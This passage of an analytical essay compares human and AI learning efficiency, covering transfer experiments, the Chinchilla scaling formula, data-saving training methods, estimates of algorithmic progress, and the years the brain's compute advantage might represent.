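Earlier studies came closer to measuring transfer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", then shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people stayed fairly accurate, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. On a set of story puzzles, GPT-4's answers also depended on the order of the answer options, while people's did not. Rewording the stories seemed to hurt both.

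*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) reviews a similar experiment with arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. Models did worse than in base 10 but better than chance. The paper takes the drop as a sign that models rely on patterns in their training data instead of applying a general method. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the size of the drop means little without human results to compare it with.

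### Do scale and broader training close the gap?

Sceptics of the gap reply that the models in such experiments were small or old. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models came close to the maximum score on 18 story puzzles when prompted to write themselves hints first, although four puzzles remained much harder for them than for people. The rise in ARC scores since 2025 suggests that newer models handle unfamiliar rules better.

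Bouchard argues that scaling improves generalization very little, if at all. On this view, a model that can do more things because its training data covered more things has been trained more but hasn't learned to generalize. In the invented example, Ben could raise his score on the bath problems from 40 to 80 by practising them. The teacher would then need a new kind of altered problem to find out whether he had become better at transfer.

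This is a sound objection to using old tests as evidence of better generalization, and it applies to any published test that developers can train for. It is less convincing as an argument that scaling achieves nothing, because broad practice can teach a general method. Someone who has solved train, bath and bricklaying problems may see that they share a structure and solve the next kind without help. It is hard to tell from outside whether the extra practice taught Ben the structure or just more cases. The difference matters little in situations that developers can foresee, but a great deal in situations they can't.

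Bouchard's standard for a real skill is even stricter because it requires learners to keep adapting, as some Grandmasters reportedly did against AlphaStar. A test with one round of altered problems measures only how a learner handles the first change.

### How well do people transfer?

Human performance is a lower standard than these comparisons often imply. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Most people knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when the stove is turned on. When the soup was on the table instead, many did not say that it would get colder. If someone turns around, a city or painting to their north is still to their north, but people were more accurate about the city.

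People averaged 71%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. A smaller model scored 61% and did poorly on the same categories of question as people did. In a second group, people often repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, and some justified them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

People also do badly in other unfamiliar cases. Chollet's 2019 paper cites studies in which people were good at finding a short route through a set of points but, when asked for the longest route, did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Lupyan had earlier found that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number.

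Some people also transfer far better than others. *Language and Experience* (2025), a study of people learning new games, included one game that required players to test combinations of objects. A quarter of the players did this systematically and matched the efficiency of a program designed to learn that way, while 40% made almost no progress. A model that beats the average player may therefore still be far behind the best.

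These findings undermine the idea that people extract a clean general rule from each lesson and models never do, but they don't show that people and models transfer equally well from the same experience. GPT-5.2 had trained on far more text than any of the 142 people had read, so its higher score may come from knowing more rather than from using each example better.

### What would tell them apart

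An experiment could measure learning speed and transfer separately in four steps:

1. Give people and models a task that is new to both, and count the examples each needs to reach a set score. Call this number n. It measures how fast they learn.
2. Change one feature of the task. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) proposes keeping a game's rules while changing its appearance, changing the controls while keeping the task, or changing the rules or goal while keeping the scene.
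3. Count the further examples each learner needs to get back to the same score on the changed task. Call this number m.
4. Work out the saving, 1 − m/n. If Ana needs 100 examples at first and 10 more after the change, she saves 90%. If Ben needs 100 and then 70, he saves 30%.

The changed task has to be as hard as the original, or the saving will partly measure difficulty. A control group that learns the changed task from scratch can check this. The test also needs enough people to show how much their results vary, and tasks that the developers could not have trained their models on.

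A harder test would reverse a rule the learner had relied on. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared people with reasoning models on games whose later levels added rules but never contradicted earlier ones. It recommends games in which a safe object becomes deadly, so that players have to give up a belief that used to work.

Researchers also need to separate discovering a rule from applying it. *Witness* (2026) tested models on puzzle games with hidden rules, giving them a card stating the rules in some runs and general advice of the same length in others. The card raised Claude Opus 5's score by 34.1 points to 97.8, and the model solved every level, so most of its difficulty had been in discovering the rules. A second model still struggled when given the rules. Counting examples alone would treat both models as slow learners, although learning was the main problem for only one of them.

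If Sutskever is right, people and models that start with the same n will differ in how much they save on the next task. If models are merely slow learners, they will start with a larger n but save as much as people do. The lever puzzles come closest to this test so far, and they fit his prediction better, because the models learned the first puzzle at least as quickly as people and saved less on the next. But this evidence covers only one type of puzzle and four models from 2025, and the best model still needed fewer attempts than people after the change.

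## Can larger models and more computation make up for less data?

The brain may learn from less data partly because it is so large. Estimates of its synapse count usually range from 100 to 150 trillion. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and rumours put one of the largest at about 10 trillion. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

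Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so some sceptics expect much of the data gap to disappear as models approach the brain's size. They add that evolution was short of data, because a person can see and hear only so much in a lifetime, while engineers were short of computation and could collect more text at little cost. On this view, the brain is an enormous network trained on very little data, and a language model is a much smaller network trained on as much text as its developer's computing budget allowed.

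Any estimate of how many parameters a synapse is worth is a guess. The complexity of single neurons suggests that a synapse may be worth more than one parameter. Branwen gives reasons to think it is worth less. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it seems to store more than a thousandth as much knowledge as a person, and people cope surprisingly well with losing large parts of the brain early in life.

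### The Chinchilla formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the effect of size in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's average loss per token.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
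- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters (the size term).
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens (the data term).
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers chose to fit the results.

The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, because the team used about the same computation to train Chinchilla on four times as much text.

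Patel used the formula in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay to argue that size cannot explain the data gap. He asked how much data a developer could save by adding unlimited parameters, and got a factor of about 10. With Hoffmann's constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so under a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters can train on only 1% fewer tokens.
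2. At the best split of the budget, this swap neither raises nor lowers the loss. One per cent more parameters cuts the size term by a% of its value, and one per cent fewer tokens raises the data term by b% of its value. The two changes cancel when a × size term = b × data term, so the size term is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size term falls to zero. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss.
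4. The data term is B/Dᵇ, so it grows 1.82 times when D shrinks by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is 8.5.

The general result is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). A and B drop out, so only the two exponents matter.

Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, lower the maximum saving to 7.1. The corrected formula puts the best split at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

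No developer can add unlimited parameters, so the table also shows smaller increases. Each row compares a larger model with the model that reaches the same loss at the best split.

| Increase in parameters | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants | Increase in computation, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
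| 20 times | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 | 6.3 | 160 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.1 | Unlimited |

Going from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion (the 20-fold row) would cut the data gap in words from 50,000–500,000 times to about 12,000–120,000 times.

The saving in data can be much larger for a model that is far from the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheap to run. Some use around 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens does no better than a model of unlimited size trained on about 90 billion, a saving of 175 times. But a factor of 25 comes from undoing the developer's choice of a small model, and only the other factor of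 7 comes from going past the best split.

Patel's figures for frontier models are 5 trillion parameters and 10 to 100 trillion training tokens, or 2 to 20 tokens per parameter. Starting from that ratio, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 3 to 8. His objection therefore holds for the models he had in mind, although the reduction would be somewhat larger for the many large models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

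### Does the formula hold that far out?

By age 18, a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word they have heard or read. Counted per token, that is about seven million times the number of parameters that Hoffmann et al. found best for a fixed amount of training compute, and no model in their experiments came close to that ratio.

Taken literally, the corrected formula implies that a brain-sized transformer, with 100 trillion parameters, that read a lifetime's 200 million words once would reach the same loss as a 73-million-parameter model trained on 1.9 billion tokens. That second model is smaller than the smallest GPT-2. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. But loss is a doubtful way to compare people with models, since according to Branwen even GPT-2 seems to beat people at predicting the next token.

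The formula appears unreliable when data is scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues found five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter whose loss was up to 70% higher than that of models trained with similar computation, and they left these out of their main fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the formula's fit as relatively poor and finds that the data exponent ranges from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size. Either end of that range still gives a maximum saving between 5 and 8, so an error in the exponent isn't enough to show that larger models can make up for the missing data.

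A more serious problem is overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse on new text. In the Chinchilla formula, more parameters always help. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, added an overfitting term that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. Their formula predicted the results of larger training runs better than five rivals in 16 of 18 tests. For a fixed amount of data, it predicts a best model size, and larger models do worse however long they train. If they are right, increasing model size without limit would reduce the data needed by less than Patel's factor of 8.5.

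Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers can avoid much of this. They trained models on 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. Under the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew, up to 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens. Bryant and Liu's formula describes a single training recipe, so the two results are compatible.

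This helps the argument from size less than it might seem to, because in Kim's fit the loss levels off at 3.43, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of that floor. Adding parameters helped more than in Hoffmann's experiments, but the benefit ran out sooner. The largest model also had only 7 parameters per token, so the brain's ratio remains untested.

### Getting more from the same text

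Patel's calculation changes only the number of parameters. Developers can also change how a model uses its data, most simply by training on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion distinct tokens and another on 44 billion tokens, four times each. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

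The benefit fades with further passes. The researchers estimated how many fresh tokens a repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times as much text, 16 passes to 10.5 times, and no number of passes to more than 16 times. Multiplying this ceiling by the 7.1 or 8.5 from unlimited parameters reduces the data needed by a factor of about 110 to 140. This bound is generous, because in Kim's experiments too many passes made the loss rise. Even with this reduction, people need several hundred to several thousand times fewer words than the models.

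Repeating the data and enlarging the model work well together. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data. Under the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters alone could cut it by only about a third. The improvement took about 7,000 times as much computation.

Another method, called ensembling, is to train several models separately and average their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text. In Kim's experiments, ensembles of 300-million-parameter models had a lower floor than a single model of any size. Combining ensembles with larger models gave results that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. In a separate test with mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the default way on all 73 billion.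 Running several models for every answer takes more computation, but the team also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. A later entry claimed a saving of about 13 times. These are the entrants' own figures, and the baseline was an ordinary model that nobody had tuned to save data. The contest's text comes to about 75 million words, which is within the range that a 12-year-old has heard, but a model that matches one trained on a billion tokens is still far from matching a 12-year-old.

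Developers can also produce more training text from the text they have. Yang and colleagues did this in 2025 by finding pairs of related documents, training a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and using it to generate new documents on the same themes. Models trained on both the original and generated text did better than models trained repeatedly on the original text alone. Their gain in question answering was up to about 60% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. The method captures connections between documents that express the same idea, which ordinary training misses, but it needs extra computation to find the pairs and write the new documents.

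Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule, before training them on text. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from what it had seen so far to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of this, models learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. An equivalent warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. Training on the automata seems to teach a general habit of inferring rules from context, which might be one of the things evolution gives a newborn. Unlike most of the other methods, this one saves computation as well as data, but the gain is small compared with the efficiency gap between deep learning and the brain.

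### Why developers have had little reason to save data

For most of the history of language models, fresh text was almost free and computation was expensive. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for the same computation, a single pass over distinct text always gave the lowest loss, so a developer with a fixed budget and plenty of text would have wasted money by repeating it. Large models also cost more every time they run, which adds up for a company with millions of users. Most of the methods described above were available years ago, but given these costs, their absence from the largest models is weak evidence that they wouldn't work.

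This is likely to change, because Kim and colleagues estimate that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. Bryant and Liu worked out an illustrative case in which the price of an example rises a thousandfold relative to computation, from about the price of web text to that of expert work. The best number of passes over the data rises from about 3 to 1,250, and data's share of the budget rises from 12% to 86%. The best model size falls from 4.4 billion parameters to about 200 million, because a large model would overfit. Expensive data would therefore favour a brain-like design only if developers had a way to train huge networks on little data without overfitting.

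### Branwen's proposal

Branwen suggests such a method in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He would train a network with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps on a small, carefully filtered set of varied text. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to very high values. A network trained with small steps can settle into the first solution it finds, which may depend on memorised details. Large steps could throw it out of such solutions (the "catapulting" of the title) until it lands in one that captures general rules.

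He expects this network to do badly for most of its training and to forget most of what it reads, much as adults forget early childhood. In return, it would generalize better and resist adversarial examples. If he is right, it would need less computation than current methods as well as less data.

No one has shown that this works at scale, and Branwen himself considers it unlikely. In Kim's experiments, the best number of passes over the data fell from 16 to 8 as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which fits the idea that larger networks need less training. But the best learning rate also fell, which doesn't fit that idea.

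A direct test might need relatively little computation. Training a 100-trillion-parameter transformer on a lifetime's words, read once, would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1/3,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips, and training would need several times as many. Branwen thinks that tests with a few trillion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and recognising small images, would be enough to show whether the idea is worth pursuing.

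### Paying for data with computation

Nearly every method shown to save data needs more computation per example. Extra parameters increase the computation for each token, extra passes process each token again, and ensembles repeat the whole process several times. The brain also seems to use more computation to learn from less data, since it probably does far more computation per word than a model does per token in training.

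The known ways of learning from less data suggest that a learner needing little data would need more computation. This weakens the argument that because people learn from little data, an AI as good as the brain would also need little computation. Byrnes accepts that the brain could coherently be pictured as a very large language model, but he rejects that picture because the brain learns continually, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. His low estimate of the hardware needed rests mainly on other grounds, so the trade-off between data and computation does not refute it.

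Extra computation cannot fully explain how people learn from so little data either. If people saved data only by computing more, their total computation should be higher than a model's, but by the central estimate it is far lower. To match Grok 4's total by age 18, the brain would have to run at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nine times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Part of the difference may come from the model's much wider knowledge or from what evolution built into the brain. Any remaining difference would have to come from a better way of learning, which more parameters and more passes over the same text would not provide.

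## Is algorithmic progress closing the gap?

Several research groups have estimated how fast training methods improve, and their figures range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Nearly all of these estimates concern compute efficiency. There is much less evidence that models are learning from less data, although the gap between the brain and deep learning is far wider in the number of words each learns from than in computation.

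### Measuring progress at a fixed ability

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of ability and tracking how much computation developers need to reach it. If last year's model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a test score and a new one needs a third of that, methods have improved threefold. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, counts better data as well as better algorithms, so it considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

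Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared the loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts. Few of the models had the same loss, so the researchers fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. Training computation depends on parameters times tokens, so the product of these two yearly gains is the yearly gain in computation. The computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell nearly threefold a year.

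Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to what current models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then separated computation from methods in three steps:

1. They took three families of Llama models from Meta. The models in a family share a training recipe and differ in computation, which shows how much capability extra computation buys. Call this k.
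2. For every other model, they subtracted the capability that its computation would explain. The remainder, b, measures the quality of its methods and data.
3. Among the highest-scoring models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, because if extra computation adds little capability, better methods must explain most of the improvement. The Llama families gave rates of 4x, 5x and 20x a year. The researchers were suspicious of the 20x rate but had no strong reason to drop it.

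The highest rates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a range of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the author listed the first model to reach the score and every later model that did so with less computation than any before, then fitted a line through them.

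| Estimate | Ability held fixed | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | About 3 times | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), models with the highest scores | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), models with the best methods | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, median across scores | Average of 10 benchmarks | 16 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
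| MIRI, weighted average across scores | Average of 10 benchmarks | About 60 times | Same |

### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's figures measure how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls once some model has it, whereas progress at the frontier is how much the best models would improve if developers found new methods but had no additional computation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that frontier progress is about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with an actual rise of 0.55.

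Matching a score is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which researchers call distillation. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. And the first model to reach a score may have used far more computation than it needed. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less computation, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the difference is too large to come from a week's improvement in training methods.

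Such cases make the estimate noisy. The fitted rate was 30,000 times a year at a score of 45 but only 2 times at a score of 50. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. The critic withdrew the claim after the author removed both models, which lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic's other objections still stand. Developers increasingly train for the tests themselves, and newer models use much more computation to answer, which isn't included in training computation. Still, both thought 3 times a year was too low a rate for catch-up progress, and they forecast 20 times and about 13 times for the following year.

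Distillation complicates comparisons between models and people, because the small model's total leaves out the resources its teacher used. Leaving them out is partly reasonable, since nobody counts Newton's working hours in the time it takes to teach a teenager physics. But the teenager learns from a few books and lessons, while the small model usually still trains on trillions of tokens.

### One large change and many small ones

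Ho and colleagues (2024) extrapolated their rate to a 22,000-fold saving over about a decade, but warned that their data did not directly show a saving that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this saving by training small models with and without popular improvements, such as new optimizers and ways of encoding word order. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving, less than the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying their separate effects. Adding improvements that other papers had measured still left the total below 100-fold.

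Most of the remainder came from changes that help more as models grow. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and keep a running summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and the researchers extrapolated to 77 times at the budgets of 2017. They estimate that switching to transformers and then to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens accounts for 88% of the progress they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

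The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2018, then kept its methods the same while using more compute every year. Its methods would seem to improve each year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, but they would show no improvement relative to the 2018 transformer.

However, the largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought regards the dependence on scale as only weak evidence against projecting past rates into the future.

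### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, builds on these experiments to sort improvements into five kinds.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizers | Under 10 times since 2018, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself |
| Longer context windows | Forms of attention that use less memory | Important, but he cannot put a number on it |
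| Tuning software to hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, spreading work over many chips | 3 to 20 times for a given set-up, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Examples written by experts, distillation | Large, but he cannot put a number on it |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, images | Important, but he doubts it counts as efficiency |

Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He splits the 600-fold fall in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for better data. Without the hardware factor, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of slightly less than 2 a year. Better learning algorithms alone account for a factor of about 1.26 a year.

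These factors are guesses Byrnes chose to fit a known total, and he stresses that he has never trained a language model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has seen its unpublished methods, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it uses may drop from 60% to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at full value has already included it.

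A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected to the last row of the table, arguing that reinforcement learning does save computation because a small model that has had it can match a much larger one that hasn't. The objection seems right, and it helps explain why rates based on benchmarks are higher than the threefold rate, which covers only pretraining. But it also shows that little of the measured progress has to come from a better learning algorithm.

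### Patel's case for data

Patel goes further and argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that data is the main driver. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because it uses computation to find good answers for the model to learn from.

Patel's evidence is that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. Rivals can pay to use a closed model and collect its answers, but they cannot see its design or training settings. Patel argues that rivals would take longer to catch up if those details drove progress.

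The short lag is weaker evidence for Patel's view than it looks. A model trained on another's answers can pick up an ability regardless of how the other model acquired it, so the lag mainly shows that abilities are easy to copy. Open developers also have good methods of their own. The final training run of the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to design changes, including a more efficient form of attention and a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Patel may still be right about data, which is also the largest software factor in Byrnes's guess about nanochat, but the spending on expert examples is better evidence for his view than the lag is.

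### Fewer tokens or better tokens?

If better data explains much of the progress, models may need fewer tokens without having become more sample-efficient. Similarly, a student with a better textbook may pass an exam after reading fewer pages without becoming a faster learner.

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared a 2012 network with GPT-3 and attributed 17% of the improvement to each token contributing more and 2% to each parameter contributing more. They could not tell whether the 17% came from models learning more from the same text, which would be a gain in sample efficiency, or from better training text.

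Compute efficiency can also rise while sample efficiency falls. The switch to Chinchilla's balance between network size and training data, one of the two large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, saved computation by training smaller networks on more text. This widened the gap between the amount of data that networks and people learn from.

The clearest record of rising sample efficiency comes from reinforcement learning. A 2021 study by Dorner, which Ho and colleagues review, found that the practice needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated control tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. Researchers in that field set out to reduce practice, often by using more computation, as in EfficientZero V2. There is no comparable record of gains for language, and in the BabyLM contest the best grammar scores rose by only about one point between 2023 and 2024.

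### The thousandfold estimate

People who build frontier models also think a large data gap remains. In a 2026 conversation among leaders of Google's Gemini project, one of them said that human learning is "a thousand times better than current LLM learning" and that models should get far more out of every example. Some who cite the estimate credit it to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, attributes the quote to his colleague Noam Shazeer, who was following up on a remark by Dean. The attribution is uncertain because the transcript also assigns the same joke to two different people.

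The speaker reasoned that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions and ends up with roughly similar abilities, better in some areas and worse in others. One trillion words would be a thousand times what the person hears. But at Patel's rate of 11 million words a year, a person needs about 90 years to hear a billion words, and the largest reported training sets now hold about 40 trillion tokens, or 30 trillion words. Those figures give a ratio of about 30,000, so a thousand is better read as a low estimate.

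The figure is a round number from a casual conversation, and it doesn't improve on the word counts already given. It is useful as testimony because the speakers know Google's unpublished methods, and they would have had no reason to call the data gap a shortcoming if those methods had nearly closed it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the project's leaders, did object that evolution had already trained people. The reply was that the "source code" is small, which is the argument from genome size.

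### Where the trends lead

The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability has already fallen to about the brain's level. By MIRI's estimate, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and it outperformed a model from 7.5 months earlier that had used about ten times as much. A brain performs 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18, according to Carlsmith's central estimate. The brain's level doesn't limit this trend, so a later model may reach the same scores with far less computation than a brain performs in childhood.

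That result covers only abilities that models already have, because researchers can't measure how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls until a first model reaches it. No model has yet learned a new job over several months as a graduate does, so there is no trend to extend for this ability. At the frontier, the compute gap is still widening, because developers put both the compute they save and their growing budgets into more capable models.

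The trend in compute efficiency could also slow, because chips cannot run at more than 100% of capacity and developers can switch to transformers only once. Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach, and expects the next large gain to require a different one. Kavukcuoglu is more optimistic, because models have become far more capable in three or four years without growing much. Measured rates have not slowed so far, but if many gains depend on scale, progress may slow somewhat unless budgets keep growing.

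Sample efficiency in language has no established trend to extrapolate. Current methods look likely to level off well above the amount of text a person needs, because even unlimited parameters and repeated passes over the text would leave them needing several hundred to several thousand times as much. Progress in compute efficiency could help indirectly by making the known ways of saving data more practical, but so far developers have mostly used it to train larger models on more data.

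## How many years of progress is the brain's advantage worth?

The compute gap and the yearly rate of algorithmic progress together give a rough number of years. If methods improve threefold every year, they improve 9-fold in two years and 27-fold in three. The time needed to close a gap is therefore:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly improvement factor)

For a gap of 500 and a rate of 3 times a year, this is 2.70 / 0.477, or 5.7 years. The first two rates in the table are estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. The third multiplies the slower of these by growth in the computation used in the largest training runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at about 5 times a year.

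| Compute gap | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 6 times a year | Years at 15 times a year (3 × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

A 100,000-fold gap is 200 times as large as a 500-fold gap but takes less than twice as long to close. Each extra factor of ten adds 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.3 years at a factor of 6 per year.

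The time needed to close the gap can depend more on the rate of progress than on the size of the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of that rate from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10-fold a year, for all software improvements together. A 500-fold gap takes 15 years to close at the first rate and 2.7 years at the second.

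### Where 500 and 100,000 come from

The 500-fold gap is the computation used to train Grok 4 divided by the central estimate for a human lifetime. Closing it would mean training a model as capable as Grok 4 with a human lifetime's computation, which is a lower standard than matching a person. This might happen sooner than the table suggests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median catch-up rate of 16 times a year, which would close the gap in 2.2 years.

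The figure of 100,000 is a projection. It comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from the organisation where Tom Davidson works on how fast AI might improve. The note reaches it in three steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. If the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. (The name was a placeholder, since the note appeared 18 months before GPT-6 Astra.)
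3. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model will have needed 10⁵ times as much computation to learn.

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times the size of Grok 4's. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI able to automate all AI research, which gives a 10,000-fold gap. They widened this to between 100 and a million and called it "a very toy calculation". Their comparison has the advantage of using a system as capable as a person, but nobody has built one. If developers reach human-level ability with a smaller run, the gap will be smaller too.

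### How far software could go beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list ways in which a learner could surpass the human brain and guess how much each is worth.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
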